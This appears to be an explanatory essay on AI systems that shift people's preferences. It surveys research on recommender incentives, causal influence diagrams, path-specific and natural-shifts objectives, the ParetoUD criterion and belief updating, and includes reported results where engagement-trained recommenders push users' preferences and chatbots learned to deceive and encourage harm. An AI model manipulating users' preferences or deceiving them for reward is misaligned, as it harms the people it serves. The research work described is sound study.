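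Krueger and colleagues tried to restore myopia by *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, though cooperation could still reach 20% when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

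### What later work has measured

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reran the news simulation with 100 random seeds and further explained why context swapping fails. Swapping slows learning at first, so preferences drift less. But it eventually makes the recommender more accurate, so users see their favourite topics more often and their preferences drift further. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

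In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users with an existing model of preference change and trained both a myopic recommender and one that optimised long-term engagement. The long-term recommender pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and the myopic one pushed them the same way but less strongly. On the team's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term policy scored 35% worse than the myopic policy, which scored 40% worse than a policy trained with a penalty for such shifts. A short horizon therefore reduced the influence in this simulation but left much of it. The percentages depend on which shifts the team chose to count as safe, which included those that a random recommender would cause.

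These experiments used small simulations, and in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still called the effect of real recommenders an open empirical question. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users, and the chatbots learned to deceive and encourage harm in conversations of one or two steps, so very short horizons didn't prevent harmful behaviour there either. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's character model one response at a time but measured each version's effect on engagement over a week. If a company builds new versions from those that do best on such tests, its release process could select for long-term influence, much as population-based training did.

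## Can the incentive to influence be cut out of the objective?

A designer can change the objective, without changing the agent's planning horizon, so that the agent gets no reward from changing a person's preferences. To do this, the designer must know every route by which those preferences affect the reward. Researchers map these routes with causal influence diagrams.

### Causal influence diagrams

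A *causal influence diagram* consists of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Some variables are decisions the agent makes, some are utilities it maximises, and the rest describe the situation. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a diagram of a recommender that chooses posts for a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The designers want the recommender to use only the direct route.

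To find out whether an agent has a reason to control a variable X, we can imagine that it could set X separately from everything else its decision affects. Let U be the total utility and X_d the value that X would take under decision d. U(X_d) is then the utility the agent would get if it kept to its usual policy but X took the value X_d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is a d for which

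E_π\*[ U(X_d) | observations ] ≠ E_π\*[ U | observations ].

For the recommender, the test is whether the same posts would get a different number of clicks if other posts had shaped the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. The agent can't change X unless a path leads from the decision to X, and it gains nothing from changing X unless a path leads from X to a utility. A diagram contains no numbers, so even when the full path exists, the incentive may be weak or absent. Applying the result also requires knowing which variables affect which, because the diagram has to be correct.

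They propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions, provided the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. A model trained on ordinary browsing records might not do this, because clicks on later posts reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

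In a DR-MDP, an influence incentive exists whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's θ evolves. An agent can have this incentive without having an instrumental control incentive. If the agent that earns reward only for behaving as randomly as possible chose Mira's videos, it would sometimes show her the shouting show and change her tastes. Her tastes don't affect its reward, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes how her tastes evolve.

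The reverse can also happen. Over two steps of real-time reward, the best policy leaves natural Bob alone, so there is no influence incentive. But the system's total reward would change if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the second step, so it has an instrumental control incentive on his θ, which here is an incentive to keep him as he is.

### Judging by the preferences a person would have had

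*Natural-shifts reward* judges each step by the preferences the person would have held at that step if the system had done nothing. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the agent maximises

E_π[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

The probabilities come from the inaction policy, so the agent can't change who judges it. Unlike initial reward, this objective accounts for people who would have changed anyway. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he returns to his natural self after one step of inaction, so his converted self judges only the first step and his natural self judges the rest. The best policy shows him one conspiracy theory and then stops, whereas the best policy under initial reward keeps him converted for the whole run.

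The objective fails in the Writer's Curse. Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet and would keep wanting to be one. The objective therefore scores every step by that ambition, exactly as initial reward does, and the assistant keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate writing.

Natural-shifts reward can also make clickbait worse. In the earlier invented example, a trusting reader scores news at 2 and clickbait at 3, and a disillusioned reader scores clickbait at −1. The inaction policy here is to show only news, which keeps the reader trusting, so natural-shifts reward uses the trusting reader's scores for every visit. By those scores, ten visits of clickbait are worth 30 and ten of news are worth 20, so the site shows clickbait every time. The real reader would enjoy the first visit and dislike the other nine, for a real-time total of 3 − 9 = −6. Natural-shifts reward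 removes the site's loss from disillusioning the reader along with any gain from changing people, so planning further ahead no longer discourages clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues add that using this objective means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have on their own. For example, it scores a therapy chatbot by the preferences its user would have had without therapy.

### Forbidding any change

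A designer can also forbid influence outright. *Constrained real-time reward* adds up the rewards given by the θ held at each step, but it considers only policies for which

P(sequence of θ | π) = P(sequence of θ | π_noop).

This works well for Mira if the baseline is a blank screen. Clips and drama episodes leave her reward table unchanged, so the app can choose freely between them, and over three evenings it picks the drama series for a total reward of 9. It is not allowed to show her the shouting show, no matter how much she would come to like it.

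The result depends on where the modeller draws the line between θ and the ordinary state. If getting caught up in a series counted as a change in θ, the app could no longer recommend the series to her either. With Bob, the system can only wait under this rule, because a single conspiracy theory changes him. Carroll and colleagues report that inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective in most of their examples.

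The condition also rules out any policy that makes a change in someone's tastes even slightly more likely than inaction would, and it is hard to think of a useful recommendation that has no such effect on anyone. A designer could allow small departures, but would then have to decide how small they must be and whether all changes count equally. Tutors and therapy chatbots, for example, are largely meant to change the people who use them.

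### Ignoring one route to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the agent affect delicate variables but remove its incentive to do so. They divide the state into a robust part, S, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a *delicate* part, Z. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify because ranking them could be unethical, and an asset's market price might qualify because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

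The agent evaluates a possible action in three steps:

1. It forecasts how Z would develop from now on if it took a default action.
2. It works out how the action would affect S and the reward, with Z fixed to that forecast.
3. It compares the resulting totals and takes the action with the highest one.

In the diagram, this means deleting every arrow from the agent's actions, or from S, into the later values of Z. No path then runs from the decision through Z to the reward, so the theorem about diagrams rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z. The forecast can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how Z usually changes, or assuming that Z stays the same. With that last choice, the method covers current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent judges future states by its present reward function. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't identify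 effects of this kind, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate and the forecast holds it fixed, the agent expects the short path to stay blocked and takes the long one.

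The agent still responds to changes that happen for other reasons. If it occasionally acts at random and accidentally pushes the person in, it takes the short path on the next step. This may be sensible in the example, which has no rescue action. But if one were available, the agent would have no reason to use it, because its objective ignores its effects on the person's position.

The path-specific method differs from natural-shifts reward in two ways. It makes a new forecast from the person's current θ at every step, and it uses that forecast in place of θ wherever θ matters, including where θ drives behaviour. The second difference matters in Charlie's case, because he drinks two units of water only if the assistant makes him anxious enough to aim for three. Natural-shifts reward depends on whether the outcome satisfies a Charlie who wants two units, and it does, so the assistant makes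 him anxious. A path-specific assistant calculates its reward as if he still aimed for two and drank one, so making him anxious neither raises nor lowers that reward.

The table applies all three objectives to earlier examples, treating θ as delicate and using inaction as the default.

| Case | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting as a conspiracy theorist | Shows him one theory, then stops | Does nothing | Shows him theories at every step |
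| Derek, starting with his ambition | Encourages him throughout | Does nothing | Encourages him until he dislikes writing |
| Charlie | Makes him anxious | Leaves him alone | Is indifferent |
| A trusting reader | Shows clickbait every time | Shows only news | Alternates clickbait and news |

Bob stays converted under the path-specific objective because each new forecast starts from his current preferences. At every step, converted Bob scores another theory at 100. The objective gives the system no incentive to keep him converted for later rewards, but the action he currently prefers also keeps him converted.

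Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but not when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while others try to sway them. But they also consider that the content a user finds most interesting might be the content that would radicalise them. A recommender designed only to show interesting content would then radicalise users even though it gained nothing from the change.

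The diagram doesn't show whether something is stable, because stability depends on what the agent does to pursue its other aims. A reward function stored on an isolated computer may well be stable, but a reader's trust in a clickbait site is not, because the most attractive headline also destroys that trust.

### Two simulated recommenders

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Farquhar's team treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty (how likely they were to return) as robust, because they thought a recommender may win loyal users through good service but shouldn't try to change their interests.

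Population-based training selected the best recommenders every ten steps, and the team changed only the score used for this selection. The score had counted clicks under users' current interests. The team replaced these with users' original interests, the interests they would have had with a random recommender, or interests that followed a simple rule in which each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grew.

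All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed, and each increased training time by less than 15%. The version based on a random recommender did slightly better than the others. The result supports the claim that the method removes an incentive, but considerable drift remained even without that incentive, because the simulated users were designed to like an article more whenever they saw it.

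In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues instead penalised changes in users' preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle, and engagement was highest when the two matched. At each step the recommender showed a feed, the user chose an item, and the user's preferences moved towards those that would make the expected future feeds more enjoyable. Users' preferences started near 130°. The team made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were near 80°, and even more predictable near 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement by moving people to 270°. With a random feed, users' preferences tended to drift the other way.

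Since a real company can't observe preferences, the team trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of feeds and choices, and kept another 2,500 to test it. The model had to learn how preferences change, but the team gave it the formula for how preferences lead to choices. The model estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules.

The team then scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had with a random feed. The penalised recommenders maximised the equally weighted sum of the three scores. Their results, calculated with the true rules, were as follows (the sums are slightly off because of rounding).

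| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by showing people content that they would originally have scored at about zero. With the penalty, it chose content that scored well by all three standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a company would probably consider large. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum of the three scores, so their high sums show that the training worked, but whether users were better off depends on whether the three standards are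 good ones.

A company would have to rely on the learned model for both training and evaluation. When the team did this, the model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-term recommender, more than double the true value of 3.36. It scored that recommender's content at 1.48 by the preferences users would have had with a random feed, while the true score was −1.83. The model therefore overestimated the recommender that most needed checking. It still ranked the penalised version higher, with an estimated sum of 15.15, close to the true value of 15.52.

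Estimating the baseline was also easier than it might be in practice. Half of the simulated histories came from a recommender that showed the random feed 80% of the time. A company that has always personalised its feeds would have few such records, so its model would have to extrapolate how people change under a random feed.

### What does "doing nothing" mean for a recommender?

Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both need an inaction policy, and a path-specific objective needs a default. A video app has no obvious choice for either, because it has to show something when a user opens it.

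Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal in which people know about all the available content and fully control how their preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such people, so the team approximates this ideal with a random feed. A random feed stops the recommender from favouring any item, but whoever fills the library still determines what people see. The simulated users also had to choose an item from every feed, though the team notes that an option to choose nothing could fix this.

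Whether a policy counts as influencing the user can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a third of the videos in Mira's app are shouting shows, and one evening of watching them is enough to make her love them. With a random feed, she has a 1 − (2/3)³ chance, or about 70%, of seeing one within three evenings. If the random feed is the baseline, her natural evolution therefore usually includes coming to love these shows. An app that never showed her one would count as influencing her, and constrained real-time reward would require the app to change her tastes as often as the random feed does. If the baseline is a blank screen, her tastes never change naturally, and the same objective forbids the app from showing her the shows at all.

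A blank screen is also a flawed baseline, because Mira would do something else with her evening, possibly on a rival app that shows mostly people shouting. Listing videos in upload order gives more influence to whoever uploads most often. Last year's recommender is easy to run and has plenty of records, but using it as the baseline treats any influence it had as natural. If the company moved the baseline forward every year, it could change its users a little each time and measure only the latest change.

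Combining baselines, as Carroll and colleagues do with initial preferences and a random feed, makes the result less dependent on any one of them. A recommender judged only by initial preferences would have an incentive to keep people's preferences as they were, and the random feed offsets this by allowing for some change. But when a change is acceptable by one baseline and not by the other, what the recommender does depends on how the two are weighted.

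## Can agreement among all of a person's selves decide?

Under constrained real-time reward, an assistant may not change a person at all, even in ways the person would welcome both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest a less strict alternative that allows influence if every temporal self rates the result at least as high as having no system. The designer then does not have to decide which changes are legitimate, because the system may act only where the selves agree.

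### A veto for every self

Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the same θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Even selves that the policy would never bring about have a vote.

Inaction always passes this test because it ties with itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A UD policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other UD policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the two conditions together *ParetoUD*.

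In a finite process, there is always a UD policy that no other UD policy can improve on for one self without being worse for another. Inaction is UD, so at least one UD policy exists. To find one that can't be improved on in this way, we can give each self any positive weight and choose the UD policy with the highest weighted sum of the EU_θ. If another UD policy were as good for every self and better for one, its weighted sum would be higher, contradicting that choice. The proof works with any positive weights, so it doesn't assume that the selves' scores share a scale.

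If one self prefers inaction to everything else the system could do, inaction is the only policy that passes. Each conspiracy theory lowers natural Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so the system must leave him alone. Tired Diana blocks her trainer's nudges in the same way. ParetoUD leads to inaction in four of the five examples to which Carroll and colleagues apply it.

The test guarantees only that no self's expected total will fall, although it is described as guaranteeing no harm to any self. Suppose one action would raise self A's total by 3 and lower self B's by 1, and another would do the reverse. Each action fails the test on its own. Tossing a coin to choose between them passes, because each self's expected total rises by 1, but one self will still end up worse off than under inaction.

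### Taylor's career

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the criterion with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In a single step, an AI system can persuade Taylor to take up one of the two careers, or it can do nothing. These scores are invented to fit their description.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
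| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three rank staying stuck last, so inaction fails the efficiency condition. A push towards either career meets both conditions.

The criterion allows either career, so a system would pass if it tossed a coin, or if it always recommended cooking because a cookery school pays its developer. Carroll and colleagues leave the tie-break arbitrary. They suggest that later work could use rules from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to share the gains over inaction fairly among the selves.

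### Charlie's anxiety

ParetoUD leads to influence in only one of the five examples, Charlie's. The assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, which gets him to drink the two units of water he originally wanted instead of one. But the anxious Charlie wants three units and scores the day at −5.

Even the anxious Charlie approves of being made anxious, because the test compares his −5 with his own score for a day on which he drinks only one unit. That score is lower if he wants three units. Suppose he loses one point for each missing unit and four points for worrying, however much he drinks. His score for the one-unit day is then −6. A Charlie who wants four units would also rather drink two than one, so every self approves.

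The anxious Charlie worries whichever day he is scoring, so his worry doesn't affect the comparison. Real-time reward does count the worry. It compares −5 a day with the −1 a day he gives when left alone, so maximizing it means leaving him alone. A criterion meant to be cautious therefore allows an influence that real-time reward rules out. Carroll and colleagues rate the result as hard to assess.

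### Which selves have a vote?

Carroll and colleagues note that counting an extra self makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and efficiency easier. The policy must satisfy one more self, and any rival policy must do at least as well for one more self before it can replace the original. Taylor's case shows how much the result depends on which selves are counted. Suppose we add the selves one at a time, ending with a drifter who likes having no career and gives staying stuck a score of 10 and either job a score of 0.

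| Selves who count | Options that pass ParetoUD |
|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | Cook or teacher |
| Undecided Taylor and the cook | Cook |
| Undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher | Cook or teacher |
| All three and the drifter | Stay stuck |

The second row is an exception to the rule about efficiency. Undecided Taylor is indifferent between the careers, so adding the cook breaks the tie and eliminates teaching. Without ties, an extra self can only make efficiency easier to satisfy.

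In the basic model, only reachable selves count, and which selves are reachable depends on what the system can do. A more capable system has more policies to choose from, but it may also face more vetoes. If a system could turn Taylor into the drifter, it would have to leave Taylor stuck, even if it would never use that ability. A weaker system that couldn't produce the drifter could help Taylor. A developer can also remove a self's veto by making that self unreachable, for instance by taking the shouting shows out of Mira's library.

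### Earlier versions in economics

Economists have long modelled a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time as a series of selves, one for each date. This lets them compare plans using the same Pareto test they use for different people. Suppose exercising lowers a woman's welfare by 6 today and raises it by 8 tomorrow, but on any given day she counts everything after that day at half its value. Exercise today is worth −6 + 4 = −2 to her, so she skips it, and she does the same every day.

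All her selves prefer exercising every day for ten days to never exercising, although each would skip her own session if she could. The first day's self scores the ten-day plan at −6 + ½(9 × 2 + 8) = 7, because each of the next nine days brings a net 2 and the day after the last session brings 8. Every later self also scores the plan above zero, the score for never exercising.

But they don't agree on when to start. The first day's self prefers to begin tomorrow, which she scores at 9. The second day's self scores that delay at 6 and an immediate start at 14. As with Taylor, unanimity rules out the status quo but doesn't determine which alternative to choose.

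In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) build a similar test from choices alone. Roughly, they count x as *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if a person never chooses y when x is available. They show that under weak assumptions P\* has no cycles, so a person can't unambiguously choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Any finite set of options then contains at least one that no other option beats. They say that no other criterion that never overrules choice makes finer distinctions. They also apply the approach to a standard model of time inconsistency.

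None of Taylor's three original selves would choose to stay stuck, so P\* ranks both careers above staying stuck but does not rank the careers against each other. For Bob, P\* ranks neither option above the other, since natural Bob would choose inaction and converted Bob would choose the conspiracy theories. ParetoUD, by contrast, requires inaction in Bob's case. Both of his options are Pareto efficient, but ParetoUD excludes the conspiracy theories because it also requires every self to do at least as well as under inaction. The selves' disagreement alone would not require inaction.

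Bernheim and Rangel concede that their relation is "not universally discerning", though they think it can be refined in principled ways. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agreed with all of his earlier positions.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even when the selves agree, their agreement may not be a good reason to act. Mongin (2015) makes this argument about the members of a society in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, people in a poor, traditional country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and would be glad if it did. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it.

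Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people share a preference but not their reasons for it. He holds that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to act, so the observer has to rely on the people's own reasons. Here those reasons conflict, and the principle of respecting unanimous preferences doesn't settle which group is right. He concludes that an international organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge.

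The same thing could happen to Taylor. Suppose the system can persuade Taylor to accept a job at a boarding school. The would-be cook expects to work in the kitchen, the would-be teacher expects to work in a classroom, and each would hate the other's job. Both selves rate accepting the offer above staying stuck, but at least one of them is wrong about what the work would be.

A modeller can partly fix this by extending the run until Taylor starts work. A DR-MDP has a single transition function, so every self's expected total uses the same probabilities for events inside the model. If the model includes the kitchen and the classroom as states, each self has to score both, and the disagreement becomes visible. The selves' differing beliefs can still affect any score that depends on consequences the model leaves out.

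Mongin also gives a version without uncertainty, where better modelling can't fix the problem. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. The "cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" want the second and regret the first. If each group scores the effect it wants at 3 and the other at −1, both give the bridge a total of 2. Mongin thinks an observer who approves of the bridge must be siding with one group's reasons.

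A defender of ParetoUD can reply that unanimous desirability only permits a policy. It shows that no self has a complaint by its own standards, which matters even if the selves would give different explanations. This is a fair defence of unanimous desirability, but the efficiency condition also rules out inaction whenever some policy is better for one self and no worse for the others. A designer who accepts Mongin's argument could keep each self's veto and let the system do nothing in such cases.

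Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree on both what is likely and what is desirable, but rejects this restriction with an example about private information. Almost all the balls in an urn are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even.

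Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume that the other drew a black one and say no. If both say no, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two. Their unanimous judgement is therefore evidence that the opposite is true. Mongin shows that the restricted principle would require an observer who maximises expected utility to accept such judgements.

This problem is probably less serious for selves who follow one another, because the later one usually remembers what the earlier one knew. It is more serious for selves in alternative futures. Taylor the cook learns about kitchens and Taylor the teacher learns about schools, but they never both exist, so they can't share what they learn.

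### Does a veto favour the status quo?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD may be too restrictive. A single self can block a change that all the others want, and the more selves the model includes, the more likely it is to include one who objects. During a depressive episode, a patient may rate treatment as worse than doing nothing. That self prevents an assistant from encouraging treatment, even if the patient's earlier and recovered selves would both want it.

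They reply that if no action passes, we may need to ask whether anyone should build the system. This is a reasonable answer for a social media feed. It is less convincing in the patient's case, because doing nothing leaves the patient ill, which harms them.

A stronger reply is that ParetoUD limits the damage when a designer misjudges which self to trust. The person can expect to do at least as well with the system as without it, whichever self's scores are used. Carroll and colleagues note that each of the seven other objectives they compare can produce policies under which the person can expect to do worse than without the system, by at least one self's scores.

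However, the promise only guarantees that each self does at least as well as under inaction, which is sometimes too little. Suppose Mira's app runs for thirty evenings, and both her original and changed selves score a blank screen at 0. The app could show 14 episodes of the drama series and 16 shouting shows. Her original self scores this plan at 1 + 13 × 4 − 16 × 3 = 5, and her changed self scores it at 80. Both do better than under inaction, so the plan is UD. It is also efficient, because giving either self more would give the other less.

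Showing only the series earns 117 by the original Mira's scores and 0 by her changed self's, and also passes. ParetoUD therefore allows the app to give up nearly all of the original Mira's gains for the sake of a self she would not want to become. An action that fails the test alone can pass when the system combines it with enough things the objecting self likes.

### Weighing the selves

If each self has a veto, a desire is binding for as long as the self who holds it counts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked whether a desire that someone has lost should count at all. The example behind the Writer's Curse is a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to. Now older, he has no wish to write. A weighted sum can give his old ambition some influence without letting it block everything else.

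In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) first considers other solutions, including the idea that a person's utility function never really changes. He then proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group, taking a weighted average of their utilities, and combining the result with the person's current beliefs about what is likely. A project description from the University of Bristol compares this method to pooling climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels, and describes choosing the weights as the major work of the book.

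*Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post that uses the decision to become a parent as its example, gives the moral argument for averaging. My decisions affect my future selves, so I seem to have an obligation to consider their values, though I may give my own more weight. My past selves may also have made sacrifices that got me where I am, and perhaps I owe them something in return. ParetoUD doesn't account for such debts, because it ignores past selves from before the run began unless the system could bring them back.

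Applied to Bob, a weighted sum avoids paralysis but may decide to convert him. Let natural Bob have weight w and converted Bob 1 − w. Switching one step from inaction to a conspiracy theory costs natural Bob 110 and gains converted Bob 200, so the system leaves Bob alone only if

110w > 200(1 − w),

which means that w must exceed about 0.65. Equal weights would convert him. There is no compromise on either side of the threshold, because the same calculation applies at every step.

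Like final reward, a weighted sum needs every self's scores to be on a common scale. Multiplying all of converted Bob's scores by 10 raises natural Bob's required weight to about 0.95. ParetoUD would still give the same answer, because it compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores.

If we judge an outcome only by the selves who would exist in it, as seems natural for a prospective parent, the zero point of each self's scale matters too. An AI system could then raise the average by producing selves who give everything high scores, much as it can under real-time reward. Pettigrew writes about people choosing for themselves, but the danger is greater when a system makes the choice and its developer profits from the result.

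A designer can combine the two methods by first discarding every policy that some self rates below inaction, then weighing the selves to choose among the rest. The weights could no longer lead the system to convert Bob, but they would still determine whether Taylor cooks or teaches.

A rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining would not need the selves' scores to be in common units even there. It picks the policy with the largest product of the selves' gains over inaction. Multiplying one self's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking stays the same. Pushing Taylor towards either career gives a product of 10 × 10 × 5 = 500. Tossing a fair coin gives 10 × 7.5 × 7.5 = 562.5, so under this rule the system would choose Taylor's career by coin toss.

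## When preferences are hidden, how does asking differ from influencing?

Most of the rules for choosing between Mira's selves assume that the app knows which self it is dealing with. A real app sees only what she plays and when she switches it off, and has to work out her θ from this evidence. The recommendations that produce the evidence may also change her.

### Keeping track of a hidden θ

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. In Mira's case, θ is the hidden part. The model adds an observation function O(o | θ, a), which gives the probability of reaction o when the app takes action a and she is at θ. (To keep the formulas short, we can leave out the ordinary state.)

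The app holds a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each value of θ. After each reaction, it applies Bayes' rule and then allows for any change in θ:

b′(θ′) = [ Σ_θ T(θ′ | θ, a) · O(o | θ, a) · b(θ) ] / [ Σ_θ O(o | θ, a) · b(θ) ]

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so the agent can treat it as the state of an ordinary MDP and plan over it.

Suppose the app assigns equal probability to Mira enjoying drama series and being bored by them. If she enjoys them, she finishes an episode with probability 0.9, and if she is bored, with probability 0.3. The app shows her an episode. If θ is fixed, the app's belief that she enjoys series rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 when she finishes the episode and falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125 when she switches it off.

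Now suppose that seeing an episode also has a 0.4 probability of making her enjoy series if she is bored, whether or not she finishes it. After she finishes an episode, the belief that she enjoys series is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85.

| Mira's reaction | Belief if θ is fixed | Belief if the episode can win her over |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes (probability 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Switches off (probability 0.4) | 0.125 | 0.475 |
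| Average | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With a fixed θ, the average of the app's possible later beliefs equals the belief it started with. This is true of any question or test, because an agent that expected the evidence to raise its belief should have raised it already. When the episode can change her, the average rises by 0.2, which is the probability that the episode converts her. So asking spreads the agent's possible beliefs apart, while influencing can also move their average. (If Mira's tastes would drift anyway, the right comparison is with the average under inaction.)

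The update is only as accurate as the observation function, which depends on how the person behaves. If Mira knows that the app learns from her, she may switch off an episode she half enjoys to send the app a message. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. What an action reveals depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if θ had been different.

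### The value of asking when θ is fixed

In the basic assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, never change, so the assistant can change only its own belief about θ. Learning more about θ is valuable whenever it could change what the assistant does next.

Suppose an episode is worth 4 to Mira if she enjoys series and −2 if they bore her, while a clip is worth 2 either way. At even odds, an episode has an expected value of 1, so the clip is better tonight. But if the app shows an episode and she finishes it, the probability that she enjoys series rises to 0.75, and later episodes have an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. If she switches it off, the app goes back to clips. She finishes it with probability 0.6, so showing it lowers tonight's expected value by 1 and raises each later evening's by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After four later evenings, the expected gain exceeds the loss.

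In conventional reward learning, the system first learns a reward function and then acts on it. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant that learns and acts at the same time can satisfy people's preferences better. It can delay a question until the answer matters, and meanwhile do work that is useful whatever the answer is. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the robot responds to the person's moves instead of waiting until it knows which recipe they want.

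Sometimes the agent has no way to ask. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the agent learns nothing about θ until a later time, when it learns θ completely. The best policy balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to pursue whichever goal the human turns out to have.

Assistance games are hard to solve exactly. Malik and colleagues note that they reduce to POMDPs, but that the number of actions in the POMDP grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. Each POMDP action must specify what the human would do at every θ, as well as what the agent does. With ten human actions and ten values of θ, there are 10¹⁰ ways to specify the human's part at every step. The solutions are also optimal only if the human plays optimally.

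*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games also remove incentives for deception. A lie might get the assistant a better rating, but the assistant's reward depends on θ, which no lie can change in the basic game. The argument is weaker when θ can change. Since θ can include a person's beliefs, a lie can change the standard by which the person judges the assistant.

### When one action both reveals and changes θ

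Suppose Mira switches off the shouting show on the first evening and watches it to the end on the next two. Someone who likes the show finishes it 90% of the time, and someone who dislikes it finishes it 10% of the time. If she liked it all along, the probability of this record is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If she disliked it at first and the first evening made her like it, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

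The record is nine times as likely if the show converted her than if she was already a fan. But if the app's prior odds were nine to one that she was an existing fan rather than a potential convert, the two explanations are now equally likely. More evenings of the show won't help distinguish them, because she now likes it under either explanation. That would take other evidence, such as an answer she gave before the first evening, or records of similar people who never saw the show.

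Whether the app needs to tell these explanations apart depends on the objective. Even when θ is hidden, the designer still has to choose which θ scores each step. The simplest POMDP scores an action by R_θ for the current hidden θ, averaged over the agent's belief, which is real-time reward with uncertainty added. The app then needs to know only what Mira likes now, and she likes the show under either explanation. Under initial reward, the app does need to tell them apart, because it should keep showing it to Mira if she was a fan from the start and stop if she became one later.

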